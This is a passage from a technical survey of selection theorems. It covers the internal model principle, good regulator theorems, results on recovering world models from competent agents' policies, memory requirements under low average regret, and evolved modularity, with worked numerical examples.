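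Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, extends the principle beyond linear systems. He assumes that regulation is perfect, that the whole system settles into a pattern set by the environment's state, and that the controller receives no outside influence while the error is zero. He also assumes that the sequence of controller states reveals the state of the environment. If α_E gives the environment's next state and α_C the controller's, there is then a one-to-one function f from environment states to controller states such that

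f(α_E(e)) = α_C(f(e)) for every environment state e that occurs once the system has settled

Because f is one-to-one, a controller that never changes can't qualify unless the environment never changes either. Wonham can also derive the feedback condition instead of assuming it, but this again relies largely on varied conditions, because regulation has to stay perfect across a rich enough range of changes to the system's parameters.

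The assumptions are demanding. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that a controller in noisy surroundings has to keep reacting, so it never runs on its own. They also find it hard to justify assuming that the environment's state determines the state of everything else once the system settles.

The conclusion is also weaker than it looks. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025) gives the example of two accurate clocks in different towns. Their states correspond one-to-one and change in step, but if someone moves the hands of one clock, the other doesn't respond. Thobani's counterexample is a bicycle's suspension spring, whose length corresponds to the height of the ground under the wheel. He argues that a real model must make predictions that help guide behaviour.

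For linear systems, the principle implies that the controller's own dynamics must include the copied rule. An observer can also recover the rule from the controller's behavior. Given a constant error, the second greenhouse controller raises its output by the same amount every hour. Wonham's general version establishes only a correspondence between states, which Baltieri and colleagues describe as a map that a theorist draws between two systems rather than a mechanism inside one of them. In both versions, the copied rule describes the disturbance, not the effects of the controller's actions.

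### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, by Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci, avoids most of these assumptions by changing what counts as a model. Their agent has an internal state x, which determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. The environment has a state y, which the agent may not fully observe. An observer chooses a set of pairs (x, y) that count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set K of good pairs is closed, meaning that the system never leaves K once it is inside. The observer can then interpret an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states

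B(x) = {y : (x, y) is in K}

The theorem is that K has these properties exactly when at least one belief is non-empty, every belief implies that the goal is currently satisfied, and the beliefs update consistently. Consistent updating means that each new belief includes every state that the old belief, the action and the sensor reading leave possible. The proof is short because B contains the same information as K in a different form.

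A thermostat shows what such beliefs look like. Suppose the temperature rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one when it is off. The thermostat reads the new temperature, turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The heater and temperature then cycle through four pairs: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, and off at 20. If K consists of these pairs, a thermostat with its heater on "believes" that the temperature is 19 or 20, and one with its heater off believes that it is 20 or 21. Even when the heater is off and the sensor reads 20, the belief is still "20 or 21", because the definition allows an agent to forget.

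Another observer might count every temperature from 18 to 22 as good and choose the largest possible K. The beliefs would then be "18 to 21" with the heater on and "19 to 22" with it off, although the thermostat is the same.

The theorem covers every good regulator because it allows trivial models. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore a single, unchanging belief. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs would change in detail as evidence came in. Their proof applies to deterministic systems and uses sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. They say extending it to random systems is not straightforward.

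This is a behavioural claim that a good regulator acts as if it had beliefs about its environment. It does not imply that an observer can recover the environment from the agent, because finding K requires already knowing how the environment works. For example, someone who had only the thermostat could not work out how fast the greenhouse cools.

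## World models recoverable from a competent policy

An agent that copes with many changes to its surroundings, or can pursue many different goals, reveals much more about its environment than a thermostat that does one job reveals about its greenhouse. If a small change in the task makes such an agent switch from one action to another, an observer learns that the two actions were about equally good at that point. The lamp machine with the dial revealed the red button's reliability in this way, and with enough switching points an observer can work out the probabilities of a whole environment.

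### Adapting to changed environments

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) applies this idea to agents whose environment changes. It describes the environment as a causal diagram with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention changes how a variable gets its value, for instance by fixing that value. The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and the environment.

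Suppose an agent predicts whether a delivery van will be late, and scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. When someone puts roadworks on the route, the van is late with probability 0.8. An observer who doesn't know this figure can find it by mixing two interventions. With probability q, the observer guarantees that the van is on time, and otherwise puts roadworks on the route. The van is then late with probability 0.8 × (1 − q). An optimal agent that knows about the mixture predicts "late" when q is below 0.375 and "on time" when it is above. The observer sees the agent switch at 0.375, divides 0.5 by 1 − 0.375, and gets 0.8. Repeating the procedure with the road kept clear shows whether roadworks affect lateness, and so whether the causal diagram needs an arrow from roadworks to lateness.

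Richens and Everitt prove that the optimal policies for all such mixtures determine the diagram and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly influences the utility. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. To keep its utility high despite disturbances, an agent has to allow for whatever directly affects the utility, then for whatever affects those things, and so on.

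If the agent's regret is at most δ after every intervention, the observer can still recover an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the van example, an agent with regret up to 0.04 could switch anywhere between q = 0.35 and q = 0.40, which puts the estimate between 0.77 and 0.83. The observer may also miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

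The theorem covers "almost all" environments. It does not cover finely tuned ones in which, for example, one variable affects how widely another varies but not its average, and only the average matters for the decision.

Richens and Everitt's theorem has demanding premises. The agent must do well under interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe, and the theorem uses a separate policy for each intervention. The theorem therefore suits an agent that knows what has changed better than one that has to find out. Richens and Everitt also excluded decisions that affect the utility by changing the environment, which rules out most of what a robot does. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed that restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

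### Pursuing many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. Every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state and chooses its actions deterministically. They define a world model as an estimate of every transition probability P(s′ | s, a) with bounded error.

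The simplest goals are to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal lists several of these in order, and its depth n is the length of the list. An agent completes an either-or goal by finishing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of an either-or goal is that of its longest sequence.

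An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would complete a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must complete it at least 30% of the time. The theorem is that for any n above 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

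| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.224 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability, so an agent can satisfy the theorem and still treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible, which is a serious gap if that event is an accident.

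Handling new goals takes less knowledge than handling changed environments. Suppose a lamp and a heater always change at the same moment. An agent can plan for any goal using the transition probabilities alone, but these rarely determine whether the lamp controls the heater or the heater controls the lamp. The agent would need to know which controls which if it had to cope with someone tampering with the lamp.

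### How either-or goals reveal a probability

A robot faces a sticky door that opens with probability p when pushed. An observer asks it to push the closed door ten times and have it open either at most k times or more than k times. The two options require different first actions, so the robot's first action shows which one it is attempting. Since the robot can always get back to the door, its best chance of achieving each option for a given k depends only on p. For p = 0.3, the chances are as follows.

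| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Optimal choice | Choices allowed at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than k | More than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than k | Either |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most k | Either |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most k | At most k |

An optimal robot switches to "at most k" at k = 3, so the observer estimates p as 3/10. A robot with δ = 0.5 may switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

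For N pushes, let X be the number of times the door opens and k* the value of k at which the robot switches. The robot chose "at most k" at k* and "more than k" one step earlier. Given its failure rate, these choices imply

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

So k* has a reasonable share of the probability on each side and can't be far from the average, Np. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, a standard limit on how much probability can lie far from an average, gives

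|k* − Np| ≤ √( Np(1 − p) / (1 − δ) )

Dividing by N gives the error of the estimate k*/N. Each push uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the first action uses one more. N pushes therefore require a depth of n = 2N + 1, so 50 pushes require a depth of 101. Substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem's formula. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

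The formula seems to imply that even a very unreliable agent must have an excellent model if it can handle deep enough goals, but *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that few agents can. It proves that for any suboptimal memoryless policy and any δ below 1, the policy's failure rate exceeds δ on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. Small shortfalls multiply, so if an agent's chance at one sub-goal is 90% of the best possible, its chance at a goal that repeats it 50 times is about 0.5% of the best possible.

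Lu and colleagues therefore assess each transition separately, using goals whose best success rate depends on that transition alone. Their error bound has one term that shrinks like 1/n and another proportional to δ. However, their procedure requires the true probability as an input to decide whether to certify the agent's estimate, so it can only certify an agent's knowledge of an environment that is already known.

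### Agents that look only one step ahead

The formula requires a depth of more than 1, and Richens and colleagues show that this restriction is unavoidable. They prove that the policy of a myopic agent, which is optimal for every goal about the next state, puts no limit on any single transition probability. If the agent chooses action a over action b to reach some target, then a is at least as likely to reach it, but both probabilities could be 0.9 or both could be 0.1.

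Richens and colleagues conclude that myopic agents don't need a world model. This is true in their sense of the term, but a myopic agent still has to know which action is best for every possible set of target states, which can be a lot of information. It needs to know how the actions rank, but not the transition probabilities behind the ranking. Goals with repeated attempts reveal those probabilities because they compare a transition's successes with its own failures.

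### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state, so those outcomes had an average probability of at least 0.2. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities.

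| Greatest goal depth used | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

For agents with little training, deeper goals hardly helped, presumably because the agents' own knowledge was the limit. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, yet the procedure worked for those whose regret was low on average. (*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) takes up the case of average regret.)

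The experiment is weaker evidence that competence requires a model. The observer had access only to the agent's choices, but the researchers had designed every agent to learn an explicit model of the environment and plan with it.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that sometimes randomise their choices. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two halves of every either-or goal would have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nothing could be learned from its choices. The error bound is also looser. For p = 0.5, 50 pushes and δ = 0.2, it is about 0.13, compared with 0.08 for an agent that never randomises.

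The result still holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all states look the same to it. This is possible because, for these goals, an agent can move at random after its first step. The robot will eventually push the door as many times as necessary, without knowing it has done so. Cifuentes accepts that this is odd and notes that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead of states. If every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

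Cifuentes's other improvement is to simplify the goals. The goal "at most 3 openings in ten pushes" can be met by 176 different sequences of results. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as "the door opens at the first push, or it fails to open s times in a row". With p = 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.343 and four have 0.240, so an optimal robot bets on the failures at s = 3 and on the opening at s = 4. These two choices show that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. The error shrinks at the rate (log n)/n, and the number of goals required for each transition grows only linearly in n.

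### What a single goal reveals

Most selected systems don't accept a new goal on request. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much can be learned about the environment from a policy that is optimal for just one reward function. The policy has no memory and chooses one of m actions for each of n states, so there are mⁿ possible policies. The reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state.

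1. Before seeing the policy, the observer treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely.
2. In almost every environment, exactly one policy is optimal.
3. If we swap the effects of two actions in some state, the optimal policy changes to match. By symmetry, each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments.
4. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possibilities to one part in mⁿ, which amounts to n log₂ m bits of information.

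For 20 states and 5 actions, this is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. No policy of this type could carry more, because writing the policy down takes the same number of bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free transition probabilities, so the policy supplies about one fortieth of a bit for each. An optimal policy for one goal therefore carries far too little information about its environment to serve as a model of it.

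The result covers only deterministic, exactly optimal policies. Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal policies and policies with memory for later work.

### Models recovered from stored values

Many reinforcement-learning agents have no explicit model and instead store Q-values, the estimates of long-run reward used in Q-learning. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover models from these values. If Q is correct for goal g, then

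Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)], summed over next states s′

where r is the reward, γ the discount on later rewards and V(s′, g) the value of being in s′. Q-learning takes the environment as fixed and adjusts Q until the two sides agree. Letcher and colleagues take Q as fixed and adjust P, so they call their method P-learning.

Each goal contributes one equation. Suppose an action can lead to state A, B or C, for which the bracketed term equals 10, 5 and 0 respectively. A Q-value of 5 could mean that the action always leads to B, or that it leads to A and C equally often. If the bracketed term for a second goal equals 0, 8 and 0, and the action's Q-value is 0, then the action never leads to B. Combined with the first equation, this means A and C must each have probability one half.

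If the environment isn't random, one goal is almost always enough to recover the world model, because different states rarely have exactly the same value. For random environments with finitely many states, the guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. Letcher and colleagues found that far fewer could work in FourRooms, a grid of 68 cells. They tested each recovered model by using it to plan for two goals the agent had never trained on.

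| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent moves as it chooses | 1 | Exact model |
| Wind turns half of all moves sideways | 4 | Plans within about 1% of optimal |
| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Plans within about 0.1% of optimal |

The setup made some of these results easier to obtain. In the windless version, the rewards included random noise to keep the states' values distinct, and in the windy version, the procedure started with the constraint that the agent could reach only neighbouring cells.

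In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the agent trained on only four goals, all about the fingertip's position. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. Planning with that model was close to optimal for unseen goals, including reaching a target joint velocity. Across 42 network sizes, agents that earned more reward had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

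This is better evidence than the 20-state experiment, because nobody gave these agents a model. But some of the accuracy may come from the recovery procedure, which looks for a deterministic model and starts by assuming that each state changes little from one step to the next. Another of Letcher and colleagues' results suggests this. They trained two agents to drive an underpowered car up a hill, one on goals about position and the other on velocity. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true model, so most of the remaining error probably came from something the two recoveries shared, such as the procedure.

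P-learning also needs more than the policy, since it uses the agent's stored values. It doesn't apply to agents that store none.

### Whether the agent has the model

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. A robot could pass the door test with a list that gives a first action for each k, plus a routine for going back and pushing again. Like the lamp machine's list, the list and routine would have no part that represents the chance of success.

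They also argue that a capable network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, must encode the model because the policy depends on the activations. That seems too strong. While the robot works on one goal, its activations need only determine one choice. An observer can recover the probability by combining the robot's choices for many goals, but the robot itself may never combine them.

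Harwood and colleagues object that the goals are "unnatural" and point out that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. For each either-or goal, the robot's first action indicates whether the door's chance of opening is above or below roughly k/N. It is therefore unsurprising that someone who sees the robot's first action for fifty such goals can work out the probability.

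Richens and colleagues reply that the proof requires competence at only a small set of about n goals, not at every goal of depth n, and that many other sets of simple tasks would probably work. However, about n goals are needed for each transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so using 50 values of k for each would take 100,000 goals. The goals in the smaller set are also still questions about transitions, so the reply shows that the agent doesn't have to be good at everything, but not that ordinary tasks would force it to learn the probabilities.

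Cifuentes's goals are a better answer because choosing between one success and several failures in a row is at least a simple bet. The experiments by Letcher and colleagues are better still because their agents learned from ordinary rewards for reaching locations.

Even with this objection, the theorem is much stronger than the good regulator theorem, which counts a constant function as a model. The recovered probabilities also have to match the real environment, whereas results like Savage's fit beliefs to an agent's choices whether or not the beliefs are true. Richens and colleagues add that if an agent is nearly optimal by the standard of its own model, the same procedure returns that model, including its mistakes. This would be useful for finding out what a misinformed agent believes, but it assumes that the agent has a model.

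The main limitation for selection theorems is that the policy must take goals as input. An assistant that follows instructions does this to some extent, but *E. coli* and most thermostats don't. For such systems, the relevant result is closer to Harwood and colleagues' 46 bits than to a full set of transition probabilities.

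## Memory required for low average regret

Richens and colleagues assumed that an agent sees the full state of its environment, and left open what it would have to learn about anything hidden. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) gives a small example of the problem. A system occupies one of five positions in a row. The "float" action moves it one step left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the step would take it past either end. The "reset" action moves it to the right-hand end. The agent can't see the position. It observes 1 if it resets the system when it is already at the right-hand end, and 0 after any other action.

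| Floats since the last reset | Chance that the next reset produces a 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.248 |
| Very many | 0.2 |

Suppose someone offers the agent an even bet on whether the next reset will produce a 1 or a 0. Immediately after a reset the agent should bet on 1, and after nine floats it should bet on 0. The last observation can be 0 in both cases, so an agent that considers only its latest observation can't bet correctly in both. Remembering a fixed number of recent steps doesn't fully solve the problem either, because after a long enough run of floats, every step the agent remembers is a float.

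Randomising can sometimes replace memory. Cifuentes describes two hidden states that look identical but require different actions to reach the goal. An agent that always gives the same response to the same observation never reaches it, but one that acts at random eventually does. Randomising doesn't help with a single bet, since an agent that tosses a coin to choose its side of an even bet wins half the time whatever the true odds are.

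### Predictions in place of hidden states

Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so we can't always tell from an agent's behaviour which mechanism it faces. Littman and colleagues therefore describe an agent's situation by what it can expect to observe. A test T is a sequence of actions together with a set of observation sequences that count as success. After a history h, the test succeeds with probability p_T(h) if the agent takes those actions. The *predictive state* is the list of these probabilities for a suitable set of tests.

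In the example, the two tests "reset and see 1" and "float, then reset and see 1" are enough. Their probabilities are 1 and 0.5 immediately after a reset, 0.5 and 0.5 after one float, and 0.5 and 0.375 after two. These two numbers determine every other prediction, though the rule for updating them isn't linear. Littman and colleagues prove that if a model with n hidden states describes an environment, a predictive state with linear rules needs at most n tests.

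In Aran Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know*, the agent sees a history and then bets on whether a test will succeed. The test's actions are the same whichever way it bets. The agent's policy may be random. Nayebi assumes only that regret is low on average over a specified probability distribution of histories and tests. The agent can therefore fail completely on some tests, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't allow.

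### From regret to wrong bets

Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m and the other side with probability ½ − m. The number m is the margin. If the agent picks the wrong side with probability w, its chance of winning is

(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw

Nayebi measures regret as the fraction of the best possible chance that the agent loses. The best chance is ½ + m, so

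regret = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

At a margin of 0.25, the multiplier 4m/(1 + 2m) is 2/3, and it is larger for larger margins. If average regret is 0.05, the average of w over all tests, counting those with margins below 0.25 as zero, is at most 0.05 ÷ (2/3) = 0.075. If only half the tests have margins of at least 0.25, the agent could pick the wrong side up to 15% of the time on that half. Picking the wrong side of a nearly even bet adds almost no regret, so low average regret hardly limits how often the agent does so.

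Nayebi first applies this to the fully observed environments of the previous theorems, using the same either-or goals about whether a transition will happen at most k times in n attempts. With a margin of 0.25, the observer's estimates of the transition probabilities satisfy

average error ≤ 1.73/√n + 1.5 × average regret

plus terms that shrink like 1/n. The regret term doesn't shrink with more attempts, unlike the error under a worst-case limit on failure.

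The averaging makes this result weaker than it looks. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. An agent that always bets on "at most k" is wrong only when k is below the expected number of transitions, and for large n its average regret is about 0.05. It would make the same bets in any environment, so an average regret of 0.05 doesn't show that an agent knows anything about its environment. In larger environments, average regret must be even lower to show this.

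### Histories that a memory cannot merge

For hidden states, Nayebi assumes that each side of the bet is clearly right reasonably often. This rules out the simplest degenerate case, in which an agent could do well by always betting on success, much as a constant regulator satisfies the good regulator theorem. The memory theorem compares pairs of histories that end in the same observation.

1. Let M(h) be whatever the agent remembers of history h. Its bet depends only on M(h) and the test.
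2. Suppose M gives the same value for two histories, and some test succeeds with probability at least 0.75 after one and at most 0.25 after the other.
3. The agent then bets on success with the same probability q after both. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second, which averages to one half.
4. By the regret formula, its regret averaged over the two histories is at least ½ × 2/3 = 1/3.

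If 30% of draws of a history pair and a test have this problem, average regret is at least 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. By the same bound, an agent with average regret of 0.05 can have the problem on at most 15% of draws.

The reset bet comes close to this minimum. An agent that merges "no floats" with "nine floats" does best by always betting on 1. It has no regret after the first history and a regret of 0.67 after the second, for an average of 0.335. Randomising between the two sides would increase this average.

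Even an agent with perfect memory loses about a quarter of its bets after nine floats, because its history doesn't determine the position. Nayebi doesn't count these losses as regret, since no agent with the same history could avoid them. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) measures the shortfall that remains in such cases relative to an agent that sees the full state.

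The theorem only limits what an agent can forget, although the paper's abstract describes the conclusion as "belief-like memory". Unlike Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem, it doesn't assume the smallest possible memory, so an agent that stores its entire history satisfies it. M can also be any function of the history, so a lookup table's row number counts as memory. The theorem does constrain the mechanism when an agent's internal state is its only link to the past, as in a network that receives one observation at a time and keeps no log, because the internal state itself then has to differ between the two histories.

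### What even bets conceal

A perfect bettor's choices at even odds don't always reveal its environment's probabilities. Nayebi proves this with a system that has four hidden states. A hidden coin flip at the start determines whether the agent will see only 0s or only 1s from then on, whatever it does. The chance of 0s is 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another. In both, the best policy is to bet on a test's success exactly when a run of 0s would make it succeed. The optimal bet on every test is therefore the same in both environments, so the bets don't reveal which one the agent is in.

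Varying the odds solves this problem. Instead of an even bet, the agent chooses between winning if the test succeeds and entering a lottery with a known chance λ of winning. An optimal agent chooses the test whenever λ is below p_T(h). Suppose the lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal agent facing the test "see 0" prefers it to six of the ten lotteries in the first environment and to nine in the second, which gives estimates of 0.6 and 0.9. If the agent randomises, the estimate is its average probability of choosing the test. For K evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi proves that

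average squared error ≤ 2 × average regret + 1/(4K²)

With a single lottery at even odds, a perfect agent's estimate could still be off by 0.5, because its choice shows only which side of one half the probability is on. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.05, the root-mean-square error could be as large as 0.32. Reducing the regret to 0.005 lowers this limit to 0.11. An agent can therefore choose the right side of most clear bets while its choices reveal little about the exact probabilities.

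Nayebi suggests that this procedure might work for advanced AI agents in open-ended settings, since it assumes nothing about how the environment changes. But it recovers only the predictions that someone asks about, one history and one test at a time. To recover the rule by which predictions change after each action and observation, Nayebi assumes that the predictive state updates linearly. An observer can then recover the rule from a finite number of bets if regret is low enough. For the five-position system, the linear version has five tests. With ten lotteries for each question, the procedure needs up to 1,250 choices, covering 25 tests at each of five histories.

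The recovered rule is a full world model, but as with the either-or goals, the questions ask for the probabilities almost directly.

### Blocks of tests and separate parts

Nayebi derives three further results by adding assumptions about the tests. For the first, the tests fall into separate blocks, and each block contains tests that call for opposite confident bets after different histories. Low regret overall then limits harmful merging within every block. For a block that makes up a share s of the tests, with margins of 0.25,

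share of draws in the block with harmful merging ≤ 3 × average regret / s

If average regret is 0.05, a block containing half the tests can have harmful merging on at most 30% of its draws. For a block containing a tenth of the tests, the formula gives 150%, so it sets no limit. An agent can ignore a rare kind of task without much effect on its average regret.

The paper calls this result "informational modularity". It shows that the memory keeps the distinctions each block needs, but not that it stores them in separate places. Suppose one block depends on a yes-or-no fact A, and the other on an unrelated fact B. A memory with two cells could store A in the first cell and whether A and B have the same answer in the second. The agent can answer every question correctly, but it must read both cells to answer questions about B. Proving that the memory has physically separate parts would require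 a different theorem, with premises that penalize such mixing.

### Regimes and emotions

The second result concerns hidden conditions, or regimes, that affect which bet is right. For example, an animal might hear the same rustle in a season with predators and in a season without them. Nayebi assumes that if two histories call for opposite confident bets on a test used in the comparison, they belong to different regimes. With margins of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, the agent can merge histories from different regimes on at most 15% of draws in which the regime reverses the right bet. This restates the memory theorem, with differences between histories labelled as differences between regimes.

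Nayebi compares the variables that track regimes to emotions, which also influence behaviour across many tasks. In *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, Anderson and Adolphs (2014) offer a way to check this comparison. They argue that emotional states in all animals vary in intensity, are positive or negative, outlast their causes, and carry over to new situations. In one experiment they cite, honeybees responded more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell after being shaken vigorously.

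A single stored bit that records the season would satisfy Nayebi's result. The bit has no intensity, is neither positive nor negative, and need not affect anything except bets about rustling. It must outlast the evidence about the season if the agent has no other record of that evidence, but an agent with a complete log could work out the season each time.

Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, also distinguishes emotions from moods, which are not brief responses, and from states such as hunger, which are not about something in the environment. By that standard, a variable that tracks a long-lasting regime looks more like a mood. Nayebi says the comparison concerns how an agent is organised, not what it feels. Even so, the mathematics doesn't establish that the agent has the organisation that makes emotions distinctive, in which one state influences many kinds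 of behaviour.

### When two agents must remember the same things

The third result is that two agents with regret approaching zero on the same tests will have the same memory, up to a relabelling of its states. For each history, Nayebi records whether each test calls for a confident bet on success, a confident bet on failure, or neither. The result assumes that each agent's memory is minimal, so that histories with identical records share a memory state. It also assumes that whenever two histories have different records, some test with a positive probability of coming up calls for opposite confident bets in the two cases.

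Minimality means that the record determines the memory, which is half of the conclusion. The other half, that the memory determines the record, requires both low regret and the second assumption.

Without that assumption, two agents can both have zero regret and minimal memory but group histories differently. In the five-position system, suppose the only test is an even bet on the next reset, and consider histories with zero, one and nine floats. Success is clearly the better bet after zero floats, and failure is clearly better after nine. After one float, the two bets are equally good, so one agent can merge that history with the zero-float history while another merges it with the nine-float history.

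More tests can't fix this at a margin of 0.25. After one float, the system is still at the right-hand end half the time. Any test that succeeds at least 75% of the time after zero floats must therefore succeed at least 37.5% of the time after one, which is too often for a confident bet on failure. The same reasoning rules out a test with the two bets reversed.

When the assumptions hold, the agents agree only about which histories to tell apart. The relabelling between their memory states can be arbitrary, so two histories with similar memory states in one agent can have very different ones in the other. Nayebi relates the result to evidence that artificial networks and brains develop similar representations, but such similarity is a stronger property than agreement up to relabelling.

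Nayebi expects predictive states, specialised modules and regime tracking to appear in many kinds of AI system as they become more capable. Nayebi also states that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. For example, if no test of the five-position system includes a reset, every observation is 0. An agent can then have no regret by always predicting 0, even if it forgets how many times the system has floated.

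## Modularity as a product of selection

Low regret can force an agent's memory to keep certain distinctions, but it does not force the agent to store them in separate places. Alignment researchers want to read a network's goal without also untangling its world model, which requires the two to be in different parts. Flint's planning agent had no separate part for either. Modularity is the division of a system into parts, with much less interaction between parts than within them. Wentworth expects theorems about modularity to lead to theorems about agents' internal structure.

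A group that Wentworth mentored in 2022 described one possible use for such theorems. Developers would find the parameters that encode the goal of a weak, harmless AI, freeze them, and train the rest of the system to be much more capable. The group doubted that this would work, and it would at least require the goal to be encoded separately from the rest of the system.

### Three meanings of modularity

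Biologists usually measure modularity by how strongly a system's connections cluster. For a given division of a network into modules,

Q = Σ [e/m − (d/2m)²], summed over the modules

where m is the number of connections in the network, e is the number inside the module, and d is the number of connection ends attached to the module's nodes. The term e/m is the share of connections that fall inside the module, and (d/2m)² is the share that random wiring would put there. A network's score is the Q of its best division. Two triangles with one connection between them have m = 7, and each triangle has e = 3 and d = 7, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36. Removing the link between the triangles raises the score to 0.5.

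Wentworth calls a system modular if its subsystems have low-dimensional interfaces, so that a few numbers carry everything one part transmits to another. Modularity can also mean that someone can change or move one part independently of the others. Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* gives biological examples of this second sense. Protein subunits keep their function when biologists fuse them to other proteins, and swapping a receptor circuit makes a bacterium follow a different chemical.

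These definitions can disagree. If two clusters of neurons have many connections between them but the signals cancel out, Q is low although nothing gets through. If a single wire joins the clusters, Q is high and the interface is narrow, but the receiver fails if the sender starts using 0 for "yes" instead of 1, so changing the sender means changing the receiver too. A computer sends a printer millions of numbers, yet the owner can replace either machine because the format is standard.

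Measuring how much information two parts share doesn't show whether they are separate modules either. Suppose one part of a network counts the ducks in a picture and another counts the shadows. The two counts will be correlated even if the parts never communicate, because ducks cast shadows. The 2022 group therefore proposed setting one part's activity artificially and measuring how the others respond, but at the time it had checked this measure only on a simple thought experiment.

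Altenberg (2005) argues that modules are useful to evolution only if the changes that mutations can produce align with those that selection favours. Modularity can make this alignment easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it.

### Goals that change but share subgoals

Simulated evolution usually produces tangled designs, even if it starts from a modular one. According to Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, this is because non-modular designs are far more numerous and usually perform slightly better. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon had found an exception. They evolved logic circuits to compute

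(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. With this goal fixed, evolution typically found compact circuits without clear parts, such as one with ten gates. They then switched the goal every 20 generations between this formula and the same formula with OR in place of AND. Evolution now typically produced circuits with three modules, one for each XOR and one for the final step. The example they show has eleven gates, so its modularity costs one gate. After each switch, mutations need to rewire only the final module. This kind of environment is called *modularly varying goals*.

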